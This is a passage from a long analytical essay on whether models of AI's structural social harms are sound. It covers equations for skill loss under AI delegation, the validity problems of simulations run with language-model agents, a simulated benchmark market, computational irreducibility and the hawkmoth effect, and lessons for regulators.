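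With the baseline rates and a K of 0.9, the critical value of μ is 0.95. In the original model, a society that has almost no skill left (H = 0.05) and delegates 95% of its tasks loses its remaining skill. With μ at 1.2, the same society takes its tasks back and regains half of full capability after roughly 70 time units. The quality of the AI and the rates at which people learn and forget are the same in both cases.

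This would be a structural model error, meaning a mistake in the form of the equation rather than its numbers, so better measurements of β would never reveal it. Even without chaos, in which tiny errors grow until they overwhelm a forecast, one missing term in a simple system is enough to change the outcome from permanent loss to recovery.

Nobody has measured how large μ is in reality, but there is some evidence that it isn't zero. The US aviation regulator has recommended that pilots fly by hand more often, which is the kind of response the term describes. AccComp suggests that μ can be very small, since the accountants did not notice what they had lost until the software was gone. The variation may also be too optimistic about timing, because it makes the response strongest when all the skill has gone, and by then people may be unable to judge the AI's work or do without it. The extra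 term shows that Park and colleagues get irreversibility by assuming a weak response, but it doesn't show that societies would recover.

### Two models that disagree about tipping

In May 2026, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, published a model of a similar harm with a different shape. It links human cognitive capacity, the quality of the data that people and AI produce, and the capability of AI models trained on that data. People who rely on AI think less, the shared stock of text gets worse, and the next models learn from it. Their equation for human capacity is

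H′ = a(1 − u) − buH + r

Here u is the degree to which people offload thinking to AI, a is growth through use, b is decay, and r is outside help such as education. If u stays fixed, capacity settles at

H* = (a(1 − u) + r)/(bu)

There is one such level for each u, and capacity moves towards it from wherever it starts. For example, with a and b both 1 and no outside help, capacity settles at 1 when offloading is 50%. If offloading rises to 80%, capacity falls gradually to 0.25. The loss is reversible, because capacity climbs back to 1 if offloading returns to 50%.

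Wu and colleagues write that at a critical level of offloading, the healthy state loses stability and the system moves to a degraded one. Their equations, as printed, don't produce this shift. At any fixed u above zero, all three equations are linear, and together they have exactly one resting point, which is always stable. The critical level in their simulation is the point where data quality changes fastest as u increases, but a smooth curve can have a steepest point without any tipping. They present the model as a framework for studying possible feedbacks, not as quantitatively validated.

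One model of lost skill therefore tips and the other doesn't. A third explains why. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who practises some tasks and delegates the rest, and they solve the model in two ways. If the learner delegates a fixed share p, skill settles at a single level:

(1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

When Δ, the strength of forgetting relative to learning, is 2, a learner who always delegates a fifth of the work ends up with a skill of 0.67, and one who always delegates half ends up with 0.33. But if the learner delegates more when the AI has been doing better and less when it has been doing worse, there are two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and one with no skill and full delegation. Which one the learner reaches depends on how skilled and how reliant they were at the start.

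The disagreement therefore comes from how the models treat delegation. Wu and colleagues fix the share of tasks given to the AI, so their model has no tipping point, while Park and colleagues let that share respond to results, so theirs has one. Real people do adjust how much they rely on a tool, which favours the second approach. But some people can't adjust much because an employer or a regulator decides which tasks go to the AI, and for them a fixed share may be more accurate.

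Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI always ends up doing worse than if they had never used it, even if its help improves their performance at first. A more capable AI can make the benefits last longer, but it also widens the range of starting points that lead to lost skill. The assisted work can therefore look good while skill declines, as happened at AccComp.

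They tried several variations, including AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others, people who overrate the AI, and people who learn from its answers. The two stable states remained in every case, although learning from the AI left people in the low state with some skill. This is useful evidence that tipping doesn't depend on one particular formula. But every variation keeps the rule that people rely more on whatever currently performs better. Adding a strong enough response to lost skill, as above, would destabilise their low state too. At their default settings, μ would have to exceed 2.25. Agreement between the two tipping models is therefore weaker support than it looks, because both assume the same rule about reliance.

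The three models agree that practice preserves skill. In Park and colleagues' simulations with K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised final capability by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. That is still below the 0.5 that Park and colleagues treat as resilient, and reaching 0.5 meant requiring 40%. The models' agreement may be enough for choosing a policy even if nobody knows which model is right.

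### What evidence would settle it?

Park and colleagues connected K with real systems by dividing AI scores by human experts' scores on four tests: general knowledge, programming, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. The average ratio was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, both in March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, the last entry in their table, in April 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, but the ratio stops at 1, so it can't reflect most of the improvement.

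If this measure is right, people have been working with AI above the threshold since early 2023, and the collapse should be under way. At K = 1, the equations no longer have a stable autonomous state. But a test score is a poor guide to how much of a job an AI can do, and Park and colleagues call their values upper bounds. The model also doesn't specify how long a time step lasts. It might be a session, a week or a year depending on the field, so a critic can't say that the collapse is late.

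A fair test would follow the same people for several years, in fields where AI is at different levels, and regularly check what they can do without it. The gradual-decay model predicts that skill falls slightly further wherever the AI is slightly better. The threshold model predicts little loss in some fields and near-total loss in others, with few in between. The test would also have to take the AI away from people who had lost a lot of skill and measure how quickly they recovered. Recovery at about the same speed as the decline would count against the threshold model. The Norwegian trial removed the AI but found no significant loss to recover from.

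Huang and Vishnoi describe how to estimate a model like this from such data. Researchers would record the share of tasks each person delegates, give each person randomly chosen tasks to do alone, and test the AI by itself. They could use the first months of data to locate the boundary between the two outcomes and predict which side each person will end up on. People who start close together but on opposite sides should drift apart, which we would have no reason to expect from ordinary forgetting. Researchers could also test the missing term in the same study by showing only half of the participants their unaided scores, to see whether people take tasks back when they learn that their skill is slipping.

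## Can simulated societies of language-model agents do better?

In the equations for lost skill, the outcome depended on how people react when they notice their skill slipping, and the modeller had to write that reaction in by hand. In a generative agent-based model, the actors' decisions, including that reaction, come from a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) instead of from rules.

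The modeller first writes a persona for each agent, such as a cautious tax accountant of 52 who distrusts new software. On each turn of the simulation, a controlling program writes a prompt that describes what the agent can see and includes the most relevant, recent or important entries from a file of its past experiences. The language model replies with an action in ordinary words. The program then works out what the action changes and adds the event to the agents' memories. From time to time, the language model condenses those memories into more general conclusions. The modeller records totals for the whole population, such as how many accountants still check the software's figures. In *Generative Agents*, a well-known demonstration from 2023, 25 agents lived in a small simulated town. A later platform runs more than 10,000, according to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity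 Gap*, a critical review of the field by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026).

### What language might add

*Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* (Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026), an essay in *Sociologica*, distinguishes two things people can mean when they call society complex. Systems complexity is the emergent kind, as in a flock of birds. Anthropological complexity is about meaning, which is ambiguous and changes when people think about it. A nation or a market, for example, exists only as long as people believe in it. Earlier models of society dealt with systems complexity and mostly left out anthropological complexity.

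Jedlička's objection to gradual disempowerment was largely about the second kind, since it concerned how workers interpret what is happening to them. An equation has to reduce that interpretation to a number such as μ. Language-model agents can argue about what a layoff means, appeal to a norm, or try a strategy that the modeller never thought of. Törnberg and Uitermark think this could force modellers to take meaning seriously. But they warn that such agents do nothing to explain how institutions, power and inherited inequality shape what people do, which are central to any structural harm.

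Odd behaviour is also harder to explain in a language-model agent than in a rule-based one, because the reason is spread across billions of parameters instead of written in a rule the modeller can look up.

### How well have modellers checked them?

Agents that talk like people may not behave like them. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that simulated human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main evidence. In these checks, researchers, outside raters or, at worst, a language model judged whether the simulation looked believable. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which is an improvement on older agent-based models, but many compared the wrong thing. For example, a simulation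 meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects users needs to reproduce how people share posts, and imitating their writing style well is little help.

Most of the studies also relied on a single run, although a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg priced a simple simulation with 100 agents at $5 a run on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, and at $100 on a stronger one. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, which comes to $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the larger figure as half a million, apparently by mistake.)

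Practice may be better in the most prominent work. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that were highly cited or came from leading conferences. Twenty tested whether their results changed with the prompt, the model or some other setting, though nine did so only partially. Seven of the 21 had no human data for comparison.

### Same persona, different layout

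*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such settings matter in two simulations, repeating each version 30 times. In the first, two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Both agents had the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, and the researchers changed only the layout of that description. Agents given a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given a paragraph of prose.

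The gap was about as large for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (77 points), smaller for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (36) and almost absent for DeepSeek-V3.2 (1). DeepSeek's result is only mildly reassuring, because a model that always made the same move would also show no gap. Changing how the game's history was presented mattered much less, usually shifting cooperation by less than 10 points.

In the second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised the share of interaction within the same camp from 54% to 57%. Changing the length of the agents' memory made no significant difference. Starting with a slightly more clustered network raised the share more, from 46% to 54%. But real networks also differ in clustering, so a model ought to respond to it, as Ye and colleagues point out, whereas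 the layout of a persona doesn't correspond to anything in society.

The first result is a problem for simulating the loss of skill across a profession. Firms that would each rather hire an expert than train one are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. If language models played the firms, the simulated profession could keep or lose its skills depending on whether the modeller used bullet points in the prompt.

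Ye and colleagues therefore want robustness audits, in which researchers change a simulation's design in reasonable ways and check whether its conclusion still holds. Stronger claims need more thorough audits. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that supports a policy needs the most. Ye and colleagues grant that every research method is sensitive to something, but argue that other fields have developed standard ways of dealing with it. They also accept that no team can test everything, and ask researchers to report what they left untested.

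### Convincing people, unconvincing crowds

A simulation could pass such an audit and still be wrong, because every version of it might share the same bias. Taillandier and colleagues describe a "micro-to-macro validity gap", in which faults in a language model spread through the agents' interactions and produce plausible patterns that have little to do with real societies.

One such fault is a lack of variety. Language models learn to produce likely text, so they tend to give typical answers. Wu, Peng and colleagues describe a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's most common guesses matched people's, but it chose unusual numbers far less often than people did. Seven of the nine studies in their review that checked for variety found less of it among models than among humans.

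That can reverse an outcome, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models help to show. Suppose each of 100 workers will join a strike once enough others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other, the third needs two, and so on. The first worker walks out, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are on strike. If every worker instead had the average threshold of about 50, nobody would be willing to go first and there would be no strike.

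Safety training could hide resistance too. AI companies train their models to be polite and harmless, and Taillandier and colleagues report that agents built on them often avoid partisan or hostile behaviour and settle into an artificial consensus. If simulated citizens gave up their influence without resisting, the model's training might be the reason, and Jedlička could fairly reject the result. The direction of other biases is harder to predict. In a simulation of Reddit that Larooij and Törnberg discuss, agents followed the crowd more than people do, which could exaggerate either a rush to delegate or a revolt.

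Taillandier and colleagues propose a test of whether the agents' conversations affect the overall pattern in a simulation. The modeller replaces the agents with simple ones that never interact but make each choice as often as the originals did. If the pattern stays the same, the conversations don't explain it. Taillandier and colleagues leave this test to future work and have no results yet.

### Too human to model?

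Better language models might fix some of these faults. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, argue that a deeper problem would remain, because a model is useful for what it leaves out. They imagine rebuilding the Bass model, a classic description of how a new product spreads, with language-model agents. The original is a single equation:

f = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of people who already have the product, and f is the share who adopt it in the next year. The influence of advertising is p, and the influence of other people is q, much like δ in Park and colleagues' delegation equation. If p is 0.01, q is 0.15 and half of the population has the product, another 4.25% will adopt it next year. Doubling q raises that to 8%.

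In the language-model version, an enthusiast called Novy talks to a traditionalist called Stony. Each step of the model covers a year, but a conversation lasts minutes, so one conversation has to represent a year of contact. Without instructions, they might talk only about the weather, so the modeller tells them to discuss the product and decide within ten exchanges. If the prompt also tells them to count how many of their friends have adopted it, the model returns to the old rule and the conversation is pointless. Stony must also stay in character while changing credibly over decades. The simulation produces a curve and a vast amount of dialogue, but it has no p or q that the modeller can adjust to find out why the curve has that shape.

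This is a thought experiment, and Zeng and colleagues did not build the model. A modeller could recover some control by changing one sentence of a prompt at a time. But the results on persona layout show how hard it is to be sure that a change in wording altered only what the modeller intended.

### When are they worth using?

Most of these critics still see limited uses for the method. If agents vary less than people do, Wu, Peng and colleagues would trust only broad patterns in the whole group's behaviour, and only if the agents' average behaviour matches that of real people. They would treat exact percentages with much more caution, and would not take a single agent's life story as evidence about society. Zeng and colleagues recommend language-model agents for settings where wording matters and events unfold at the speed of conversation, such as mock trials and staff training.

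Taillandier and colleagues set different conditions for using language-model agents for different purposes. They accept them in educational games. For exploring hypotheses, they require a pattern to persist under new random numbers, reworded prompts and a change of language model. For explaining causes, they would accept only hybrids, in which a conventional simulation keeps track of facts such as money and location, and the language model handles limited decisions. The hybrid must also explain more than simple rules could. They consider precise forecasts unsupported by current methods. These conditions rule out one of the five senses of capture, forecasting a path, and make it hard to defend a claim that a model represents a mechanism.

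### A simulated market for AI tests

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid to study a structural problem within the AI industry. AI companies compete on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what their systems can do. Companies improve whatever the tests reward, and customers and investors follow the scores. Users may then get systems that score well but don't meet their needs, even if nobody cheats.

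The simulation covers 40 months. Language models play six AI companies, a regulator and four kinds of funder, and they see only the information such institutions would have. Fixed rules control the scoring, the news coverage and 51 groups of customers. Each AI system has a level of ability in each of six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. The benchmark score and customers' satisfaction are both weighted sums of these levels, but they use different weights.

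The researchers found that keeping benchmarks secret brought scores closer to satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, but the gap grew on the other three, including the clinical and legal ones, because the secret versions weight the abilities slightly differently. To use invented numbers, a system with 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge scores 0.605 on a medical benchmark that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35. If the secret version weights knowledge at 0.45 and reasoning at 0.55, the score rises to 0.665, although the system is no better at medicine.

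There is no real market in which every benchmark is secret, so Dave and colleagues tested the result by trying to make it disappear:

- They replaced the language models with simple rules. The direction of the change was the same on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.
- They made the benchmarks secret without changing the weights. The stable pattern vanished, and each gap grew in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly as if by chance.
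- They repeated the study with two other language models, which supported the result, though with only three runs each.
- They took the systems' final abilities and simply recalculated the scores with both sets of weights. This gave the right direction for all 13 benchmarks, whereas starting abilities gave the wrong one for three. The simulation was therefore needed to show which abilities competition would build up.

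These checks are careful, but they also suggest that the language models contribute little to this finding. Simple rules lead to nearly the same result, and in those runs the change in weights accounts for at least 93% of the shift. The language models may matter more for other questions. In a small comparison about conflicts of interest among evaluators, language models and simple rules produced opposite effects on market concentration, and no outside evidence shows which is right.

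The result also depends on the modellers' choices. The clinical and legal gaps never grew in the rule-based runs that started with a different set of benchmarks. Four of the 13 results flip if only the customers who care most about safety are counted. The simulation would be useless as a forecast, because the same company could finish with anything from 7% to 74% of the market, depending on early accidents. Dave and colleagues aim only to get the direction and order of effects right, and they state that the simulation "predicts no real market".

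### Reactions to something new

The most serious structural harms would happen under conditions with no close precedent, such as an economy that no longer needs most people's labour, but language models are trained on text about the past. Larooij and Törnberg warn that the models can behave erratically in unfamiliar situations, and that a modeller may be unable to tell whether a strange result reflects the situation or a failure of the model.

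Familiar situations cause the opposite problem, which Törnberg and Uitermark call "theory leakage". The training text includes a lot of social science, so agents may simply act out published findings. Human disempowerment by AI may be unprecedented, but people have written plenty of novels, papers and manifestos about it. An agent playing a laid-off accountant might start a revolt against AI because that often happens in such stories.

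A model trained on the past could still simulate how people react to new situations, because people also meet them with old ideas, and the model might combine those ideas much as people would. This is hard to check. A correct "prediction" of a past event is weak evidence, according to Wu, Peng and colleagues, because the model may identify the event even if researchers remove the names. A better test would be to publish the simulated reaction in advance, for instance before a large employer hands a department's work to AI, and compare it with what the staff then do. Repeated successes would be useful evidence about how people resist while they still have wages, votes and the power to strike, but much weaker evidence about what they would do after losing them.

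## Does complexity put these harms beyond prediction?

More lifelike agents would not help much if complexity itself made societies unpredictable. Critics give three reasons to think it does, which people often conflate. First, some outcomes may be impossible to work out without simulating every step. Second, every model leaves something out, and the missing part may matter. Third, an equation that is only slightly wrong can ruin a forecast even if the data are perfect.

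### Outcomes with no shortcut

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale pattern weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but nobody can derive it except by simulating them. Similarly, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running them all. Many processes take less work to predict. In Wu, Kang and colleagues' model of offloaded thinking, for example, the formula for H* gives the level at which human capacity will settle, so we don't need to calculate the path to it.

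Wolfram studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change at once by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Some produce patterns that soon die out or repeat, while others produce patterns that look random. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld explain Wolfram's suggestion that complex systems are so hard to model because of irreducible processes in nature. According to *Prediction* (2010), a system picked at random from all possible systems with fixed rules will be irreducible with probability 1.

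But societies are not random draws from a mathematical space, and whether they are irreducible is an open question. *Governing the Rule Space* (Uricchio and Scagliola, 2026) applies the idea to the regulation of quantum technology, but treats it as an assumption rather than a demonstrated property of legal systems. Even if societies are irreducible, they could still be simulated. Bedau's definition assumes that a simulation would give the answer, and a computer can simulate a decade in an afternoon. Irreducibility would only rule out getting the same answer with less computation, for instance by studying a causal map.

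Simulating a society exactly requires the exact starting state of every part, which nobody has. So the practical question is whether a rougher description would be enough to predict these harms.

### What a rougher description can keep

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such descriptions by coarse-graining, which means replacing fine detail with a few aggregate quantities that may follow simpler rules. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and searched for a new rule that worked directly on the block values. For every starting row, running the original rule and then summarising the result had to give the same answer as summarising the row first and then running the new rule.

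Take rule 146, which usually produces a random-looking pattern. A cell becomes 1 if the cells to its left, in its own place and to its right are 001, 100 or 111. Otherwise it becomes 0. Now group the cells in threes, and count a block as 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. Three steps of rule 146 then amount to one step of the much simpler rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if both of its neighbours are also 1. Here is a short row with nothing but zeros beyond its ends:

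| Step | Individual cells | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

Applying Rule 128 to the top line of the last column gives the bottom line directly. From the rule, we can also tell that no solid block will be left at step 6. The individual cells will still be changing then, and their pattern will keep spreading, but anyone who only wants to know how long the solid blocks last can ignore them.

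Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including many whose output looks random. They could not tell whether the other 16 are impossible to coarse-grain or only need larger blocks than their computers could handle.

For irreducible rules, the result is weaker than that total suggests. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of irreducibility for only one of the 256, rule 110, and the predictable version they found for it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row, so a description that records only that sequence is blank from the first step on. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* gives a better example, an automaton with 14 cell states that can imitate any other automaton. Its designers had left parts of its rule open, and when these are filled in suitably, a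 version with four states tracks three kinds of lasting structure and misses everything else.

They also argue, from numerical experiments, that almost every rule has a coarse-grained version at a large enough scale. But that version may be as uninformative as the one for rule 110. Researchers can choose only among the descriptions that the rule allows, and those may leave out the quantity they care about.

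Irreducibility therefore rules out one kind of capture, which is forecasting every detail. Forecasts of aggregates may still be possible, and a model can still represent the mechanism. For example, a person can write out the mechanism of rule 110 in eight lines and still have to run every step to find out what it produces.

### Leaving something out

The philosopher Paul Cilliers argued that a complex system is incompressible, meaning that any description simpler than the system itself loses part of it. Any model has to simplify, and because small causes can have large effects in such systems, modellers can never be sure that what they left out was unimportant.

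Lissack and Richardson criticize Wolfram on related grounds in *When Modeling Social Systems, Models ≠ the Modeled*. They argue that studying a model isn't the same as studying the people it stands for, and they fear that funders will come to prefer simulations to fieldwork. They quote Cilliers's remark that a good model does not "allow us to escape the moment of interpretation and decision". AccComp supports their point about fieldwork, since researchers learned through interviews what had gone wrong there.

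Cilliers's premise is true, but an omission spoils a model only if it affects the question the model is meant to answer. Rule 146 is a counterexample to any stronger claim. If a row of zeros contains a single 1, the disturbance spreads outwards forever. The block description leaves out that 1, since it counts a block such as 010 as 0, yet its forecast that no solid block will ever appear is always correct. *Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) gives a more familiar example: the molecules of air in a room move chaotically, but their pressure, volume and temperature obey a one-line equation.

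The argument also applies to verbal accounts, which leave out at least as much as mathematical models do. Helbing, in *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems*, notes that one observer may consider a detail important while another considers it irrelevant. When scientists try to turn a narrative into a computer program, the narrative is often so ambiguous that different programmers would build different models from it. Incompressibility is therefore no reason to prefer a verbal account of disempowerment to a mathematical one.

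Still, only evidence can show that an omission is harmless. Park and colleagues left out people's reaction to lost skill, and that omission was not harmless. Helbing recommends using several models that simplify in different ways, even if they contradict each other. This helps only if the models omit different things, and both tipping models of lost skill omit people's reaction to it. Cilliers's argument refutes any claim that a model represents a mechanism completely. It is also a reason to distrust untested forecasts and policy rankings, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

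### A slightly wrong rule

A tiny error in the starting data can spoil a weather forecast, which is called the butterfly effect. Forecasters deal with it by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting probabilities. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that this remedy fails if the model's equation has the wrong form. Erica Thompson named this problem the hawkmoth effect, because hawkmoths are related to butterflies but better camouflaged.

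Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let x be the population as a share of the most that the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that each week

x → 4x(1 − x)

but the true rule is slightly different:

x → 3.6x(1 − x) + 0.32(x − 2x³ + x⁴)

For the same x, the two rules differ by at most 0.005 after one week. Suppose the pond starts at exactly 0.2 and the forecaster knows it.

| Week | Forecast | True population | Gap |
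|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.272 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.660 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 | 0.256 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 | 0.529 |

The forecast is respectable for a month. By week 8, the forecaster expects the pond to be 40% full when it is 93% full.

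Predicting probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 nearly identical starting points under both the right rule and the wrong one. The results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but had almost nothing in common after eight. They repeated this for 2,048 starting situations, and the wrong rule gave roughly the right probabilities after eight weeks in only about a quarter of them.

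Even the four-week forecasts were dangerous to rely on. Frigg and colleagues simulated a casino that used them to set its odds. Gamblers who followed simple betting rules and knew no more than the house bankrupted it in all 2,048 cases, usually within a few rounds. In the one case they examined further, the house survived once it treated every outcome as at least 20% likely. They conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model, in which effects aren't proportional to causes, should first have to show that small errors in the model's form cause only small errors in its forecasts.

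### How common is the hawkmoth effect?

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) reject that demand in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. (Winsberg and William Goodwin had already disputed the argument in 2016.) Nabergall and colleagues agree that small differences between models can matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York, the European weather model forecast its landfall very accurately, while a similar American model predicted that the storm would head out to sea. But most small changes to weather and climate models have no such effect, and Nabergall and colleagues see nothing in the mathematics to suggest otherwise.

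Frigg and colleagues appealed to theorems about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its rule leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. Because this must hold for every such change, a system can lack structural stability even though most small errors in its rule have little effect on its behaviour.

In the limiter model built by the AI Safety Camp team, if capacity accelerates at a rate of 0.5, a limiter that responds at 0.499 allows exponential growth, while one that responds at 0.501 makes capacity level off at 501. Stability fails exactly at 0.5, where the smallest change alters the eventual outcome. But at time 10 capacity is 6.03 with the 0.499 limiter and 5.98 with the 0.501 limiter, and at time 30 it is 16.2 and 15.8. A forecaster who confused the two limiters would still make nearly correct predictions for a long time,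 despite being wrong about the distant future.

Nabergall and colleagues also consider the fish pond an unusual case. Its two rules count as close because their results differ little after one step, but almost any alteration passes that test if it is small enough. Some rules that pass soon diverge from the original and others never do, and the example doesn't show which kind of error modellers usually make. Frigg and colleagues had admitted that they had no rigorous proof that the effect is general. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that the criticisms fail. They now limit the claim to models whose dynamics lack structural stability, whereas the earlier claim covered any nonlinear model with the slightest error.

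The critics have the better case on generality. The models of lost skill settle at a steady level instead of fluctuating like the fish, so small errors in them usually stay small. In Wu, Kang and colleagues' equation, a decay rate that is 1% too high makes the settled level of capacity about 1% too low. The tipping models are more sensitive, because if a society is near the boundary, a small error can place it on the wrong side.

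But the critics say modellers must look at the evidence case by case, and this is less reassuring for models of AI's social effects than for models of the weather. Forecasters check their predictions against the weather every day, so they know roughly how much their errors matter. Nobody has a comparable record for gradual disempowerment. Leaving a process out of a model is also more dangerous than getting it slightly wrong. Nabergall and colleagues mention the hole in the ozone layer, which depends on chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds. A model without those reactions would never produce the hole, whatever data it started from.

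Where the hawkmoth effect occurs, it prevents reliable forecasts of a system's path, even probabilistic ones. It also limits the length of the record a model can fit, and it can make a ranking of policies wrong if the ranking depends on the system's state on a particular date. Frigg and colleagues still think such models can show how a system works.

### Which aggregates would work for a society?

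Some questions about the fish can be answered even with the wrong rule. By weeks 16 and 32, the two sets of results looked more alike again because both had spread out into a similar long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues warn that this can't be expected in general, and that systems such as the climate have no fixed long-run pattern. A wrong model could likewise answer some questions about AI's effects on society only if we can find aggregate quantities that follow rules of their own.

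Traffic is an encouraging example. Under rule 184, each 1 represents a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted the cars in each pair of cells and found a rule for the counts that shows where the jams are without tracking individual cars. Helbing reports that models of real motorways can identify the possible states of traffic, the conditions for each, and the probability that free flow will break down. They can't forecast when it will, and that timing may determine whether a stretch of road takes 2 minutes or 20 to drive. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar distinction for complex phenomena in general.

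For societies adapting to AI, the candidate aggregates include average skill, the share of tasks that people delegate, and labour's share of income. The long stability of labour's share in the United States suggests that some aggregates are steadier than the individual lives they summarize, but past stability doesn't give us a rule for how they will change. The stricter test from cellular automata requires any two societies with the same aggregates to have the same aggregate future.

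Average skill fails this test even in Park and colleagues' own learning equation. Two professions that don't use AI could both have an average skill of 0.5. If everybody in the first has a skill of 0.5, the average rises at 0.255α. If half the people in the second are masters with a skill of 1 and half are novices with a skill of 0, the average rises at only 0.005α, about a fiftieth as fast, because the masters have nothing left to learn and the novices learn very slowly. A model would need to track at least the spread of skill as well as the average. Park and colleagues' simulation of varied people can't show whether real people follow these equations, because it uses the same equations.

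Helbing lists several reasons why good aggregates may be harder to find in societies than in physics. Aggregates work best when the details settle much faster than the totals change, but in societies the two often change at similar speeds. Researchers usually have only one history to study, and the rules themselves can change. Even so, he thinks modeling society mathematically is less hopeless than most social scientists believe, though harder than most natural scientists expect.

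A suitable aggregate could also give early warning without a forecast. According to Sornette, a system about to tip often recovers more slowly from shocks, its fluctuations grow, and its parts move more closely together. Park and colleagues' equations imply the first of these signs. Near autonomy, a small burst of delegation fades more slowly as the AI's capability, K, approaches 1. At their baseline rates, the burst halves in about 7 time units when K is 0.8, 28 when K is 0.95, and 139 when K is 0.99. An employer could look for this by lending staff a new tool for a week and measuring how quickly they go back to working without it.

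The sign's reliability depends on the model behind it. In Wu, Kang and colleagues' equation, capacity returns to its settled level at the rate bu, which rises as people offload more. Recovery would get faster as the harm got worse, so an observer watching for a slowdown would be falsely reassured. AI might also improve so quickly that K passed 1 before anyone had finished measuring a recovery. Sornette reports that his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of large falls in the Chinese stock market, but he doesn't say how many of its warnings were false alarms.

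### Acting without a forecast

Kolt and colleagues assume that regulators will have to act under deep uncertainty, and they draw three lessons from the study of complex systems.

- Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale. A lockdown works best before a disease has spread, when the evidence for it is weakest, and the case for acting can get weaker as the evidence improves. Since people can't inspect every AI system by hand, automated oversight may be necessary despite its flaws.
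- Rules should change as new information arrives. The European Union's AI Act and the American government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk both have procedures for revision, but neither specifies what information should trigger one. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness can be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency beforehand.
- Regulators should accept a lower standard of proof for risks that could spread through connected systems. For example, they might tighten a safety standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. Kolt and colleagues criticise the AI Act for defining systemic risk through effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", because cascading harms may be neither until it is too late.

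The third lesson depends on the fact that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of precaution often only adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution imposes a burden of 1 unit a month and that a harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every month. After a year, the precaution's burden totals 12 units and the unchecked harm has reached 4,096, so even a 1% chance of such a harm would justify the precaution. If the harm instead grew by 1 unit a month, it would reach only 13, and the precaution would be worthwhile only if the harm were more than 90% likely.

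So a regulator needs some idea of which harms compound, and that requires a model of the mechanism but not a forecast. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how interconnected the systems are and whether they contain feedback loops. That is a sensible start, though some loops will be too weak to matter. The benefits lost to precaution can also compound. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the objection that precaution sacrifices the gains from new technology, and claim only that the comparison of harms and benefits favours precaution in certain cases.

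Loss of skill may be one of those cases. Requiring professionals to do some work without AI would take up a roughly fixed share of their time, and regulators could tighten or relax the requirement as results from tests of unaided work came in.

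## Can anyone gather and measure what such a model needs?

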